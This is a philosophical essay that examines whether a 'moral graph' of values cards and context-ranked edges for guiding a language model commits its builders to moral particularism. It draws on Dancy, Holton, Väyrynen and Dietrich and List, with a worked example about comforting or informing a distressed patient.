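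Crisp argues that this language explains the cases that impress holists. Telling a lie is sometimes dishonest and sometimes not, but dishonesty always counts against an act. In the same way, it may be callous to tell a woman the odds when she is panicking and considerate to tell her before a deadline. Telling her is kind in only one case, but kindness counts in favour of an act in both. McNaughton and Rawling add that whenever there is a moral reason not to lie, the lie also does something that always counts against it, such as harming an innocent person or breaking faith with someone. They admit that this may not be very interesting, because the idea of breaking faith already includes having a reason not to do it.

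Dancy writes that "almost all the standard thick concepts" are of variable relevance, so an act's being honest or just need not always favour it. Complaints that someone is too tidy or that a carnival was not lewd enough seem to support this, but Väyrynen (2011), in *Thick Concepts and Variability*, argues that such phrases are poor evidence. "Too" and "not enough" compare an amount with some standard, and they can turn praise into criticism without any change in the word they modify. A voter who calls a factual reply "too honest" for someone in distress may still think that honesty counts in its favour.

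The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes Rebecca Stangl's view that a virtue can count for or against an act depending on the context, while a vice always counts against it. Stangl holds that an act is right insofar as it is virtuous overall. Each virtue has a target, and a vice is a tendency to miss such targets. Mercy can count against an act if it explains why someone badly missed the target of justice, but a vice always involves missing some target. In the deadline case, an adviser's kindness might stop them from telling the woman what she needs to know, and it would then count against what they did, whereas cruelty would count against it in any context.

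If Stangl is right, rankings among virtues can reverse, but a warning against a vice should apply in every context. A moral graph has no obvious place for such warnings, because its cards describe what to attend to in order to choose well. In a dissertation, Loveless defends the stronger view that every virtue comes with a negative principle. For example, if justice is a virtue, any unjust behaviour is wrong.

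Others distinguish being a certain kind of person from acting in a certain way. Constantine Sandis argues that "be kind" may hold without exception even though one should not always act kindly. *Non-Idealised Virtue Epistemology as Particularist Virtue Theory* likewise argues against the idea that a character trait can be a virtue in some contexts and a vice in others, and explains the supposed examples by variation in actions. On either view, Comfort First could be an admirable value even under a deadline, when comforting the woman is not the first thing to do.

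Detailed cards can prevent some of these reversals. If the graph had a single card for honesty, voters might rank it above tact in one context and below tact in another because they were thinking of different kinds of honesty. That is less likely with separate cards, such as the three honesty cards in the case study's paper, "Epistemic Humility", "Honest Exchange" and "Embodied Authenticity".

But an item on a detailed card can still count for a choice in one context and against it in another. Cullity observes that many ordinary reasons refer to states of mind that may be good or bad. That someone wants to know something is usually a reason to tell them, but not if they want to use it in a swindle. The Plain Facts card has the same weakness, because "the facts a choice depends on" could include the facts a swindler needs to choose a victim. One remedy is to write the exception into the card.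 Cullity thinks a specific enough description can give a reason that never varies. For example, he thinks that making others suffer for your own enjoyment always counts against an act. But each added exception makes the card narrower and so less likely to apply again.

### Telling the explanations apart

Researchers could test whether the losing value still counts by showing participants two equally kind replies to the distressed woman, one of which also includes the odds. If most people prefer the reply with the odds, the facts still count in its favour, and a change in weights or in other facts is the more likely explanation for the reversal. If people see no difference, the facts may have stopped counting in that context. If they prefer the reply without the odds, the facts count against including them, at least on balance.

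It would be better to ask separately what counts for and against each reply, because McNaughton and Rawling argue that the same fact can count both for and against an action. A cold day in Moscow is a reason for a visitor to wear a coat, but if they want to impress their hosts, it is also a reason not to. Likewise, the odds might both inform and frighten the woman. People who would rather leave them out may still think they count in favour of a reply that includes them.

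It would also help to ask, in the spirit of Ross, whether an adviser who holds back the odds owes them to the woman later. If people say yes, that would suggest the reason to share them was outweighed, although people might only mean that she will be able to take them in by then.

Researchers could test whether other features of the situation explain the reversal by keeping the woman's distress the same and varying whether she has a decision to make and how much harm a delay would do. If these changes alone reverse the ranking, comfort and facts may each have had the same weight in both contexts. Researchers could also ask what a person following Comfort First would look for in each context. If the answers differ, participants probably have two values in mind.

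These tests would need more votes than the case study collected. If 15 voters each decided by coin toss, a story would get nine or more yes votes about 30% of the time, so some reversals could arise by chance. Two persuasive stories could also produce a reversal by themselves.

A committed atomist could explain any of these results by saying that part of a whole reason was missing. The results would still help a designer decide whether a model replying to someone in distress should leave out the odds or include them gently after some words of comfort, since the edge alone is compatible with either.

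## Whether the design commits its builders to particularism

Suppose the holist is right that telling the woman the odds counts in a reply's favour when she must decide today but counts for nothing when she panics, and that considerations throughout a moral graph vary with context in this way. Anyone who endorsed that graph would have to be a holist. To show that they would also have to be a particularist, Dancy needs to infer particularism from holism, and his critics reject that inference.

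### Holism without particularism

In the second half of Cullity and Holton, Richard Holton illustrates the critics' point with a compost heap. The worms in a heap die if it becomes too acid or too alkaline, so strongly alkaline material is good for an acid heap and bad for one that already has too much lime. Composting is holistic in Dancy's sense, but nobody concludes that it has no principles. The principles just have to refer to the state of the heap as well as the material going into it.

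Moral principles can do the same. Väyrynen's example in *Reasons and Moral Principles* is that having promised to do something is necessarily a reason to do it, unless the promise was given under deception or duress. This principle includes the reason's disablers, so it is general and has no exceptions, even though a promise is not always a reason. One could write a similar principle for the woman: the fact that a reply gives someone the odds is a reason to send it, unless they are too panicked to take the odds in.

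Kant, one of the most famous defenders of principles, may have been a holist about happiness. McKeever and Ridge read him this way, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the debate. On their reading, the fact that an act would advance someone's happiness counts in its favour only if the happiness, and the way of getting it, are consistent with the categorical imperative. Otherwise it is no reason at all.

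Some philosophers accept holism about reasons or reject exceptionless moral principles, but not both. Cullity notes that Crisp and Raz deny that exceptionless principles lead from plain descriptions to moral verdicts, yet argue against holism. Jackson, Pettit and Smith believe in such principles but are prepared to accept that a reason for an action in one case can be a reason against it in another.

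According to Holton, particularists need a further premise, that infinitely many considerations can matter. The principle about the odds has one exception so far, but there may be others. The woman may have asked not to hear the odds, or the figures may come from patients much older than she is. A long principle could include every exception unless the list never ends, and an example of holism shows only that there is at least one.

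Dancy answers that even if principles are consistent with holism, holism would make them "cosmic accidents". If what counts as a reason depends on the context each time, it would be luck if the results fitted a simple statement. Generalists reply that this depends on what goodness is, which holism leaves open. If being good just is being a non-malicious pleasure, then pleasure counts in some contexts and not in others, and the principle stating this is no accident. Piller (2006), in *Particularism and the structure of reasons*, goes further and argues that principles best explain why holism is true. On this account, the principles govern a weaker relation than being a reason, which Piller calls being "normatively connected".

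The principles for a compost heap are no accident, because the worms need certain conditions and whether something is good or bad for the heap depends on how it affects the worms. A utilitarian thinks that happiness plays the same role in ethics. A particularist thinks that nothing does, but the two sides disagree about this, so it can't be a premise of the argument. McKeever and Ridge call the argument from holism "unsound or question-begging", and the appeal to cosmic accidents does seem question-begging. If anything commits the builders of a moral graph to particularism, it must be something other than holism.

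### Five ways to oppose principles

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry distinguishes five kinds of particularism. The table compares each kind with the stored triples as guidance for a model, the interviews and votes that produce them, and what Klingefjord and colleagues say about values. "Compatible" means someone who accepts that part of the design could either hold or reject the view. No part of the design entails any of the five.

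| View | Triples used as guidance | Interviews and votes | Stated philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|
| There are no moral principles | Compatible if "principles" means standards, in conflict if it includes guides | Compatible | Compatible |
| We lack sufficient reason to believe in any | Compatible for standards, in conflict for guides | Compatible | Compatible |
| Every moral truth has a principle behind it, but no finite set covers them all | Compatible | Compatible | Compatible |
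| Moral thought does not depend on principles | Compatible | Compatible | Compatible, and leans towards it |
| We should not be guided by principles | In conflict | Compatible | In conflict |

An edge looks like a small principle. One edge, for example, ranks choosing by curiosity as wiser than choosing by discipline whenever motivation is an issue, and anyone who applies it to a new conversation assumes that the ranking would hold there. The edge meets one of Väyrynen's conditions for a principle, that it support claims about what would be the case, but fails the other because it leaves out what makes curiosity wiser. An edge can therefore be a guide but isn't a standard. Someone who thinks there are no standards can consistently build a moral graph, but not if they also think that no general claim is fit to guide decisions, because they would be giving a model 100 such claims.

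The interviews and votes don't require the builders to accept or reject particularism. When a participant offers a rule, the chatbot asks what good thing the rule protects, and a utilitarian would ask the same question.

Klingefjord and colleagues write that their definition of "wiser" lets them approach morality "without relying on some final justification", such as a categorical imperative or a rule to maximise pleasure. But people can believe in something without relying on it, as a carpenter can believe in quantum mechanics without using it to build a table. The remark therefore doesn't show that they reject moral principles, or even doubt them.

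The definition of "wiser" is also general, since it is the same for every context. A particularist can accept it as a definition, even though it may look like a universal principle at the centre of the design. Väyrynen similarly allows that particularists needn't deny "murder is wrong" if "murder" simply means wrongful killing.

### Holton's principles with a "that's it" clause

The third view in the table is Holton's principled particularism. Holton denies that any one finite set of principles yields every true moral verdict, but accepts that each true verdict follows from some finite set. Arithmetic is similar. Gödel showed that no finite set of axioms yields all its truths, yet any single truth follows from some finite set, if only because one can add it as an axiom. People do not think this makes arithmetic arbitrary or impossible to learn.

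Moral principles seem to have exceptions. For example, you shouldn't kill, but you may kill in self-defence. Holton says that the second principle supersedes the first because it covers only some of the cases the first covers and gives an incompatible verdict. To keep both principles true, Holton adds a clause to each. The first becomes "If an act is a killing, *and that's it*, you shouldn't do it." "That's it" means that no other true principle supersedes this one, given the facts of the case. When someone kills in self-defence, the clause is false, so the principle against killing remains true but doesn't apply.

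A moral graph can have this structure. Suppose the woman is in distress and must also decide today. The distress edge puts Comfort First above Plain Facts and the deadline edge puts it below. Participants might then endorse a third edge:

- ("When someone in distress must decide today", "Comfort First", "Plain Facts")

This edge supersedes the distress edge, and all three edges can be true if each includes an implicit "that's it". Someone may later add a fourth edge for people who have asked not to hear the odds. Klingefjord and colleagues want every extra participant to improve a graph, with values "relevant to more contexts, with more precision", so they do not consider a graph finished.

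But a generalist would also expect additions, because votes on only three scenarios would leave gaps even if some finite set of principles covered everything. The format also has no "that's it" clause and no rule that the narrower context takes precedence, so the builders would have to add both.

Holton thinks principles are good for justifying verdicts but much less good for finding them, because we can never be sure which set of principles to start with. Klingefjord and colleagues want to use the graph for both. For justification, they want users to be able to trace a model's reply back to the values and votes behind it. They also want the model to find out what to say by looking up the winning value before it replies. A principled particularist should expect the graph to work better for tracing replies than for finding them.

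### Moral thought without principles

Participants judge the stories without being given a principle. This seems to fit well with Dancy's later view that moral thought does not depend on a supply of principles, but it shows only that people can judge without consulting one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, people can just "see" that a sentence is ungrammatical even if rules govern grammar. The voters might likewise rely on moral principles they can't state.

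The paper's philosophy gives Dancy more support. Klingefjord and colleagues follow Taylor in describing moral learning as a "locally-justified transition" that people can make "without referencing an ultimate grounding or universal rule". If a parent can be justified in moving from discipline to curiosity without any universal rule, then at least this piece of moral thought does not depend on one.

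However, the sentence is about justification, and what justifies a belief can differ from what makes it true. Smelling the milk can justify my belief that it is off, while general facts of chemistry explain why it is off. Similarly, the parent's change of mind might be an improvement because of a standard the parent never thought about. Dancy denies that there has to be such a standard, and the paper doesn't say either way.

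Klingefjord and colleagues also write that people who enter a new area of life face challenges that "aren't simply applications of a simple rule or calculus". This claim too is weaker than it sounds. One of their examples of a value special to medicine is informed consent, and hospitals have written many rules about it, so a value can belong to one area of life and still lend itself to rules. Most generalists also agree that applying a principle takes judgement, so a generalist could accept the sentence.

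### Guidance by principles

The design conflicts most clearly with the view that we should not be guided by principles. Klingefjord and colleagues consider telling a model to be "good" or "wise" and leaving it to use what it has implicitly learned about how this varies with context, an approach that might appeal to a particularist. They write that this "could work", but they prefer written guidance because people can check it. If the model relied on its trained judgement, they argue, nobody could know what its values were, or make sure that they were the best values and not average or biased ones.

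In one of their plans for training, someone identifies the context of a conversation and looks up the highest-ranking value for it, and then a person or a language model rates each possible reply by how well it follows that value. A particularist could accept the comparisons as rules of thumb, which people can set aside. But this plan has no step for checking whether a comparison holds in a given conversation.

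The cards suit a particularist better than the arrows do, because a model that attends to what is on a card still has to judge what it finds. The philosopher John McDowell, who inspired many particularists, wrote that a person knows what to do by being "one who sees situations in a certain distinctive way". A values card is a reasonable attempt to write down one such way of seeing. A graph could even omit the arrows and let a model use its own judgement to choose among all 85 cards. Klingefjord and colleagues reject that option because the cards alone do not show which value should take priority.

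### Whether PageRank is a rule for combining reasons

The graph's builders use a finite formula, PageRank, to pick the winning value. Particularists like Dancy deny that any finite formula describes how reasons combine into a verdict, so the builders may seem to have rejected particularism. Berker (2007) argues in *Particular Reasons* that this denial leaves particularists with no clear idea of what a reason is.

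Berker describes a framework that particularists share with many of their opponents. Plain facts about an act give rise to reasons, each with a direction and a weight, and the reasons together determine whether the act is right. Particularists say that no finite formula governs either step. Berker compares this with a simple Newtonian world, where the pull of one body on another depends only on their masses and positions, and the pulls add up. If each pull also depended on every other body, and nobody could state how it did so or how the pulls combined, it would be hard to say what "the pull of this body" meant.

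A particularist can define a reason only as something that counts towards an act's being right, or simply in its favour. Holism rules out two other definitions. A reason can't be something that would settle the matter if nothing else counted, since it would then point the same way in every situation. Nor can it be something whose removal would weaken the case for the act, since removing one consideration may change the others. Berker thinks the first definition makes sense only if the formula for combining reasons respects their direction. Suppose a reason against telling the woman the odds has a strength of −3. If the formula squares that number, the reason adds 9 to the case for telling her. If it multiplies −3 by another reason against, of strength −2, the two together add 6. In either case, "reason against" would no longer mean anything. Particularists therefore have to claim that the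 formula respects direction, but Berker doubts that they have any grounds for this claim, since they also say that nobody could write the formula down.

Lechler (2012), in *Do Particularists Have a Coherent Notion of a Reason for Action?*, replies with an example. Suppose that reasons against an act count double in some situations and once in others, and that no finite statement can specify where they count double. Nobody could write down a formula for their weight, yet they would always count against the act. Lechler adds that a particularist can see what a reason contributes in one situation without knowing the formula for all situations. If reasons have kept their direction in every case so far, that is some evidence that they always will.

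Suppose the reasons for an act add up to 5 and the reasons against it add up to 4, which leaves 1 in favour. Adding a new reason for the act, worth 1, also doubles the weight of the reasons against. The total falls to 6 − 8 = −2, so the new reason seems to have counted against the act.

Lechler answers this with a case about a bar. The band there plays badly, which is a reason not to go. We then learn that they play folk music, which we don't much like, and this is another reason not to go. Yet we become *less* reluctant, because we can put up with bad playing in folk music. The new fact counts directly against going but indirectly weakens the first reason. Lechler thinks only the direct contribution has to match the reason's direction. In the invented case, the new reason contributes +1 directly and −4 indirectly.

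I think this saves the particularist's notion of a reason. Berker also suggests that particularists could stop talking about separate reasons and say instead that whole situations make acts right or wrong. But the argument from holism is about reasons, so they could then no longer use it.

The use of PageRank doesn't settle whether the builders are committed to particularism, because PageRank combines participants' votes, not their reasons. Participants do any weighing of reasons before it runs. Appeal judges may likewise decide a case by majority, but the majority doesn't make a legal argument correct. The choice of damping factor can also change which value ranks first. If ten values point to A and A points to D, A ranks first at the usual setting of 0.85 but D ranks first at 0.95, even though the new setting doesn't make D wiser.

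PageRank also picks a card, which doesn't settle what to do. A model that receives Comfort First may detect both that the woman is frightened and that she wants to talk quickly, and the graph contains no formula for weighing one against the other. Someone who thinks that no finite formula combines reasons can therefore use PageRank if they accept that it will sometimes choose the wrong value, which the builders can also accept.

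### How wide a context is

Whether a graph looks particularist depends a good deal on how much each context covers. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest that a context might be a short phrase, a whole prompt, or "a certain range of tokens in a conversation or action trajectory", meaning a stretch of text in a conversation or of steps in a task. "When advising someone in distress" fits many conversations, whereas a stretch of one conversation may occur only once.

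Suppose a context described the woman's situation on one evening in complete detail. The edge would then record only that comfort was wiser than facts on that occasion. Väyrynen points out that a principle can be universal, in that it names no particular person, time or place, and still be so narrow that it applies to a single case. A graph made of such edges would be a list of verdicts, which particularists can accept. Holton says they even have to accept that an infinite list of every possible action and its correct verdict would capture the whole of ethics. Such a graph would be compatible with every view in the table but useless for advising anyone else.

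With the context "When advising someone in distress", the edge covers many people, and exceptions appear, such as the distressed nurse who fully understands her own test results. If we widen the context again, to "When advising anyone", Comfort First outranks Plain Facts in all these conversations. If every context in a graph were this wide, the graph would be a code with a fixed order of priority among values. Builders who believed such a code was correct would be hard to tell from generalists, though they could still hold Dancy's later view, which allows for such patterns.

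All these cases use the same format and differ only in the phrase in the first place of the triple, which a language model wrote in the case study. The builders can't make a context as narrow as a single occasion, because the occasion would be over before anyone could vote on it. To guide a model, the graph needs contexts that recur, and some of those will have exceptions.

How the builders handle exceptions can tell us more about their position. Holton compares moral principles with legal precedents. A court's decision carries an implicit "that's it", and a later court that rules differently usually points to a new fact rather than declaring the old decision wrong. Builders who thought of edges this way would respond to the nurse by adding a narrower context and keeping the old edge. A generalist would expect these additions to slow down and eventually stop, while a principled particularist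 would expect them to continue as long as people brought new situations. A graph that grew for years could give some evidence about who is right. The evidence would be weak if a language model still wrote the contexts, because it might describe very different situations in the same few words.

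## Reading the edges as general principles

A generalist who expects the list of exceptions to end should be able to write down the general principles that a moral graph contains. The obvious way is to turn each edge into a universal statement. With C for Comfort First, F for Plain Facts and ">" for "is wiser than", the two edges of the example become:

- In every conversation with someone in distress, C > F.
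- In every conversation with someone who must decide today, F > C.

But suppose the woman with the worrying test result is in distress and must also decide today, and nobody has voted on this combination. Together the statements imply that each value is wiser than the other, so at least one statement is false. The participants may still have judged well if they were thinking of people who were only in distress or only short of time. A generalist therefore needs principles that allow exceptions but still make it possible to work out what to do for the woman.

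### A table from contexts to rankings

The contradiction disappears if someone lists every context, including combinations, with the ranking that holds in each. Distress alone gets C > F, a deadline alone gets F > C, and distress with a deadline gets whichever ranking is right. Particularists can accept that such a table exists, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the debate, both sides generally agree that it would not be a moral principle.

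One objection is that the table is disjunctive. Read as a single statement, it ranks C as wiser than F if the context is distress after a diagnosis, or after a bereavement, or after an arrest, and so on, without identifying anything these cases have in common. Another is that complete descriptions of contexts include irrelevant details, such as the name of the clinic. Väyrynen points out that adding irrelevant information can destroy an explanation. In an example from the philosopher of science Wesley Salmon, a man takes his wife's birth-control pills and does not become pregnant. No man who takes them ever does, but the pills don't explain why. The table doesn't explain its rankings either, since the woman's row contains a ranking but no reason for it.

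Dietrich and List (2017) describe a mathematical version of this table in *What Matters and How it Matters*. They represent a moral theory by the properties it treats as relevant and the way it weighs them. If "being reply x in context K" counts as a property, they can represent any set of verdicts, however odd, by ranking "being the comforting reply in distress" above "being the factual reply in distress" and adding a separate ranking for every other case. They call such representations "gerrymandered" and "unilluminating".

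A table that contains only what people voted on also omits most combinations of contexts. Six contexts can occur in 63 combinations, counting single contexts, so a table with six rows omits the other 57, including the woman's case.

### Five forms that allow exceptions

Philosophers on both sides of the debate have proposed principles that can have exceptions and still be true. One example is Holton's "that's it" clause. Mark Lance and Margaret Little defend generalizations that hold in privileged conditions, and Väyrynen has a theory of hedged principles. The logician John Horty developed a theory of reasoning with prioritized defaults. Ravi Thakral thinks moral principles are generics, sentences like "tigers have stripes". The table applies each proposal to the distress edge.

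| Proposal | The distress edge written out | What makes an exception |
|---|---|---|
| Holton | If someone is in distress, and that's it, then C > F | A true principle about a narrower situation gives an incompatible ranking |
| Lance and Little | In privileged conditions, C > F for someone in distress | The conditions are not privileged |
| Väyrynen | If someone is in distress, then C > F, provided that the basis for this ranking is present | The basis is missing |
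| Horty | If someone is in distress, conclude by default that C > F | Another default defeats or excludes this one |
| Thakral | Comfort comes before facts for people in distress | Some people in distress differ, as some tigers lack stripes |

Holton introduced his clause because adding a premise to a valid deductive argument can't make it invalid. So if "she is in distress" were enough to prove that comfort comes first, learning about the deadline could not overturn the proof. With the clause added, the argument stays valid, but learning about the deadline can show that one of its premises, "that's it", was false.

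Under the definition in Cullity and Holton, only a narrower principle can supersede another, and neither of the two edges is narrower than the other. If these two were the only true principles, "that's it" would be true for both of them in the woman's case, and the contradiction would return. Holton's reading therefore requires at least one narrower edge for people who are in both situations at once, but it doesn't determine which value that edge would put first.

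Holton discusses a loophole in this definition. Suppose someone adds a false edge that puts facts before comfort for people in distress. Instead of refuting it with the true principle that comfort comes first, we could write a narrower principle: "If someone is in distress and grass is green, and that's it, then C > F." Since grass is always green, this would supersede the false edge in every case, and an edge that never applies would count as true. Holton answers that a principle with an idle clause isn't a moral principle, though he admits that the details are hard to work out. A moral graph could have a practical version of this problem. If a language model writes a context like "When advising someone in distress on a weekday", and the narrower context always wins, a few votes about weekdays could override the general edge. The builders could check for idle words by deleting them and seeing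 whether people still vote the same way.

On Lance and Little's view, the privileged conditions need not be common. Most fish eggs never become fish, but a biologist can still say that fish eggs develop into fish when conditions are right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, a generalization such as "lying is wrong" may fail because something else matters more, as when a murderer at the door asks where a victim is. It may also fail because it has lost its point, as in a game where deception is part of the fun. If the privileged conditions for comforting someone include having time to talk, and those for a quick decision include a clear head, then neither the distress edge nor the deadline edge covers the woman, and nothing follows about her case. To get a prediction, the builders would have to specify the privileged conditions, which the triples don't record.

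Thakral's view has a similar gap, because two generics can both be true of groups that overlap. Linguists often represent a generic with an unspoken operator, Gen, in place of "all" or "most". The distress edge becomes Gen *x* [*x* is in distress] [C > F for *x*], which doesn't imply a ranking for any particular *x*. But Thakral adds that generics differ in how many exceptions they allow. "Mosquitoes have wings" allows few, whereas "mosquitoes carry West Nile virus" is true even though very few mosquitoes do. A moral principle might even have no exceptions, like "in chess, bishops move diagonally". If the distress edge had few exceptions and the deadline edge had many, comforting the woman would be more likely to be right. But the votes don't measure how many exceptions an edge has. Even if 80% of voters accept the distress edge, it may not be right for 80% of people in distress.

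Horty's theory can give a definite answer if someone supplies an order of priority. A default theory consists of facts, defaults and a partial ordering of the defaults. The facts about the woman trigger both "distress → C > F" and "deadline → F > C". If the deadline default has higher priority, it defeats the other, and F > C follows. If neither has priority, a reasoner can accept either conclusion but not both, and a cautious reasoner would accept neither. Logicians illustrate this with Richard Nixon, who was a Quaker and a Republican, assuming that Quakers are by default pacifists and Republicans are by default not pacifists.

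People often give priority to the more specific default, so that "penguins don't fly" defeats "birds fly", but they can't do that here because neither distress nor a deadline is a special case of the other. Participants would instead have to rank the edges, which they aren't asked to do when building a moral graph. Horty also allows one default to exclude another from consideration, which works like a disabler. For example, the fact that someone can't take in numbers might exclude the deadline default. The defaults stay the same from case to case while the reasons they supply vary, so the theory is another example of how holism can coexist with principles.

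Roughly, a hedged principle connects a reason to what Väyrynen calls its normative basis, which explains why it is a reason in the cases where it is one. Suppose the basis of the distress edge is that frightened people can't take facts in, and the basis of the deadline edge is that people suffer later if they choose without the facts. If the woman is too panicked to understand the odds, only the first basis is present, because hearing the odds would not help her choose, so comfort comes first. If she can understand them, only the second basis is present, so telling her the odds comes first. Either way there is a definite ranking, and a model could find out which one applies by asking her a question.

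The other four forms can't give this much from the same two edges without a further vote, a priority or a list of privileged conditions. But it depends on knowing the right basis, which the triples don't include. If comfort comes first because the odds would hurt her, both bases may be present at once, in which case the hedged principles conflict.

### What a fixed weighing keeps constant

The model in Dietrich and List makes it possible to say exactly when a ranking should carry over to a new context. It has two parts. A relevance function, N, specifies which properties matter in each context, and a weighing relation, ⊵, compares sets of properties. If [K] is the set of options available in context K, and N(x,K) is the set of relevant properties that option x has there, then the right options are:

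R(K) = {x ∈ [K] : N(x,K) ⊵ N(y,K) for all y ∈ [K]}

An option is right if its relevant properties weigh at least as much as those of every other available option. A utilitarian theory, for example, treats only total welfare as relevant and ranks 15 units above 10.

This applies to the moral graph if we treat each edge as a verdict on a choice between a comforting reply and a factual one. In this example, two properties of a reply matter in every context, and their weights are invented. Making the woman feel less alone has a weight of 3, and giving her odds that she can take in and use has a weight of 5. The weighing relation compares the totals.

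| The woman's situation | Comforting reply | Factual reply | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panicking, no deadline | 3 | 0 | C > F |
| Calm, must decide today | 3 | 5 | F > C |
| Panicking, must decide today | 3 | 0 | C > F |
| Distressed but able to follow, must decide today | 3 | 5 | F > C |

The first two rows match the recorded edges, and the other two are predictions. The relevant properties and their weights stay the same, but the ranking changes because the factual reply has one of those properties, giving usable odds, only in some situations.

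A ranking of two replies therefore carries over from an old context to a new one only if each reply has the same relevant properties in both and the weighing relation is the same. The contexts can differ in every other respect. A reply's properties may also depend on which other replies are available. Dietrich and List use an example from Amartya Sen: a polite guest may take the medium slice of cake when there is a larger one, but not when it is the largest left. Similarly, a factual reply might be considerate when the only alternative is silence, but callous when a gentler reply is possible.

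A ranking carries over to other contexts more easily if the weighing is separable, which is how Dietrich and List define atomism. Adding the same property to both sets of properties then never changes which set ranks higher. If comfort beats facts when both replies are informal, it also beats them when both are formal. Under a holistic weighing it might not, because formality could make facts seem authoritative but comfort seem cold. An atomist can therefore ignore whatever the two replies have in common, while a holist has to check whether it affects the ranking.

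In one of Dancy's examples, the illegality of an act usually counts against it but may count in its favour if someone is protesting against a bad law. Dietrich and List find two claims in this example. One is that the weighing isn't separable, so illegality weighs differently in combination with other properties. The other is that different properties matter in different contexts. Either can be true without the other. In the woman's case, panic might make the odds irrelevant, or the odds might stay relevant but count differently in combination with fear.

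### Edges that no fixed weighing can produce

Suppose that only the properties named on the two cards are allowed. The comforting reply makes the woman feel less alone and the factual reply gives her the odds, but whether she can use the odds is not an allowed property. Then no fixed weighing is consistent with both recorded edges, because the first requires "less alone" to outweigh "gives the odds" and the second requires the opposite. The relevance function can't explain the difference either, because Dietrich and List require it to treat contexts with the same properties alike, and no allowed property distinguishes these two.

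They prove a general version of this test. For choices between two options, it implies that if one set of properties is ever right when the other is available, it must be right whenever those two are the only ones available. A reversal between identical pairs of sets fails the test, but a cycle of three values would not, because the weighing relation can be intransitive.

One way to repair the model is to count the context labels as properties. "Less alone, in distress" can then outweigh "gives the odds, in distress", while the deadline versions go the other way. But under a separable weighing, comfort has to stay ahead when we add the deadline to both sides of the distress comparison, and the facts have to stay ahead when we add distress to both sides of the deadline comparison. Both additions produce the same pair of sets, which describes the woman's two replies, so a separable weighing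 has to leave them unranked. An atomist who uses only these properties therefore can't rank her replies, and anyone who does rank them counts as a holist on this definition.

The other repair is to describe the replies in terms of what they do for her, as the weighted table did with "odds that she can take in and use". Dietrich and List prove that any set of verdicts that fits their model also fits a version in which the same properties matter in every context, though some of these properties may have to refer to the context. They discuss a theory on which parents should count their own child's welfare double. Suppose Alf and Bert each choose between an outcome where Alf's child has 10 units of welfare and Bert's has 4, and another where Alf's child has 5 and Bert's has 10. Alf's totals are 24 and 20, so he should choose the first. Bert's are 18 and 25, so he should choose the second. The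 weights seem to change with the person choosing, but if we describe the outcomes as good for "my child" and "the other child", the same principle applies to both parents.

"Odds that she can take in and use" might play the same role as "my child". But new edges could make this property inadequate too. In a third context, someone who must decide today might ask not to hear the odds, though they would understand them. If participants say that comfort is wiser there, the replies have the same two properties as in the ordinary deadline case but the opposite ranking, and the model fails again. We could add the property of respecting what someone has asked for, or let the weights vary by context. Dietrich and List show that most theories with varying weights can be rewritten with fixed weights and more relevant properties, so we can't tell from the edges which description is correct.

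A generalist can always defend reading the edges as general principles by adding properties, even one as specific as "being the comforting reply in this context", but the principles then amount to a table that assigns a ranking to each context. Dietrich and List say that one must decide, at least provisionally, which properties are admissible before asking whether a set of verdicts fits their model. Researchers could do this for a moral graph by writing down the properties before collecting votes and then counting the reversals that no fixed weighing of those properties could produce. A short, natural list that still fit the votes in many new contexts would be good evidence that the edges reflect general principles. If the list needed a new property for almost every edge, the principles would mostly restate the edges.

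### Cards that balance two values

Values cards can also be general themselves, when a card describes one of Chang's values that balance two others, such as honesty and tact. Klingefjord and colleagues say that participants ranked neither curiosity nor a healthy family environment above the other because no obvious balancing value "tells us when each applies, and why". A card describing such a balancing value would sound very much like a principle. Its account of when each value applies would support claims about new cases, and its account of why would explain them.

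As an invented example, suppose voters find a new value, "Facts at Their Pace," wiser than both older values. Someone with this value attends to signs that a frightened person can take in a number, the time left before the choice closes, the one fact that matters most to that choice, and ways of staying with the person while they hear it. In the distress context, the arrows run from Plain Facts to Comfort First and then to the new card. In the deadline context, they run from Comfort First to Plain Facts and then to the new card. The new card is at the end of both chains, so PageRank puts it first in both contexts. The old reversal is still in the graph, but a model would now get the same card whichever context it matched the woman to.

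Whether the card amounts to a principle depends on its wording. As written, it only lists what to look for. If the woman is calming down a little and the clinic closes in an hour, two conscientious people could both follow the card and disagree about whether to tell her the odds now. In Dietrich and List's terms, the card helps specify which properties are relevant but not how to weigh them. If it added "tell them as soon as they can take it in, and in any case before the choice closes", it would contain a principle for reaching a verdict. The elicitation interviews discourage such rules.

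Even the version without that sentence is fairly general, because it implies that someone's ability to take in a number matters wherever the card applies. Ross's theory has the same structure: it has principles about what matters but none that determines the final verdict. A particularist could also use the card, by treating its items as reminders of what might matter. So a balancing card need not be a principle that determines verdicts, but it is hard to see how anyone could learn from it "when each applies, and why" without some principles of Ross's kind.

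Klingefjord and colleagues also allow for balancing values, which describe how to do both things at once or how to do a third thing that addresses the underlying issue more directly. A reply that comforts the woman while giving her one figure would do both. A card like that doesn't specify when facts should give way to comfort, because neither has to give way to the other.

The easiest way for a card to win in every context is to be vague. A card about "whatever this person most needs to hear" would cover comfort, facts and nearly anything else, and a language model could write an appealing story about someone who came to live by it. Klingefjord and colleagues criticise another project for principles such as "Choose the response that has the most good qualities." A balancing card can be almost as vague. It would then seem to transfer perfectly, but only because it left every decision to the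 model using it.

### Default reasons

Dancy accepts general patterns without, he thinks, accepting principles, by treating some considerations as reasons by default. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, this means that if a pain isn't bad, something must explain why, but if it is bad, no further explanation is needed. The distress edge could have the same status. If comfort doesn't come first for someone in distress, something about the case must explain why. Cullity has a related category, the presumptive reason, which need not settle what to do and, unlike one of Ross's reasons, need not count in every case.

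Critics object that this view is really a form of holistic generalism. "Pain is bad by default" is a general claim that supports predictions about the next pain and identifies what makes it bad, so it seems to meet both of Väyrynen's conditions for a principle. McKeever and Ridge argue for "default moral principles" that look very similar, under which a feature supplies a reason other things being equal.

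A particularist might reply that moral thought doesn't depend on defaults. Someone could see that a particular pain is bad without having any view about pain in general, and that is enough for Dancy's later position. This reply is stronger than saying that default status comes without a complete list of the things that can cancel it, so nobody can deduce from it that the next pain will be bad. The principles in the previous sections also lack complete lists, and Holton's clause is true or false whether or not anyone can list the principles that might supersede it. The objection therefore works against anyone who denies that there are moral principles of any kind, including those with exceptions, but it doesn't refute Dancy.

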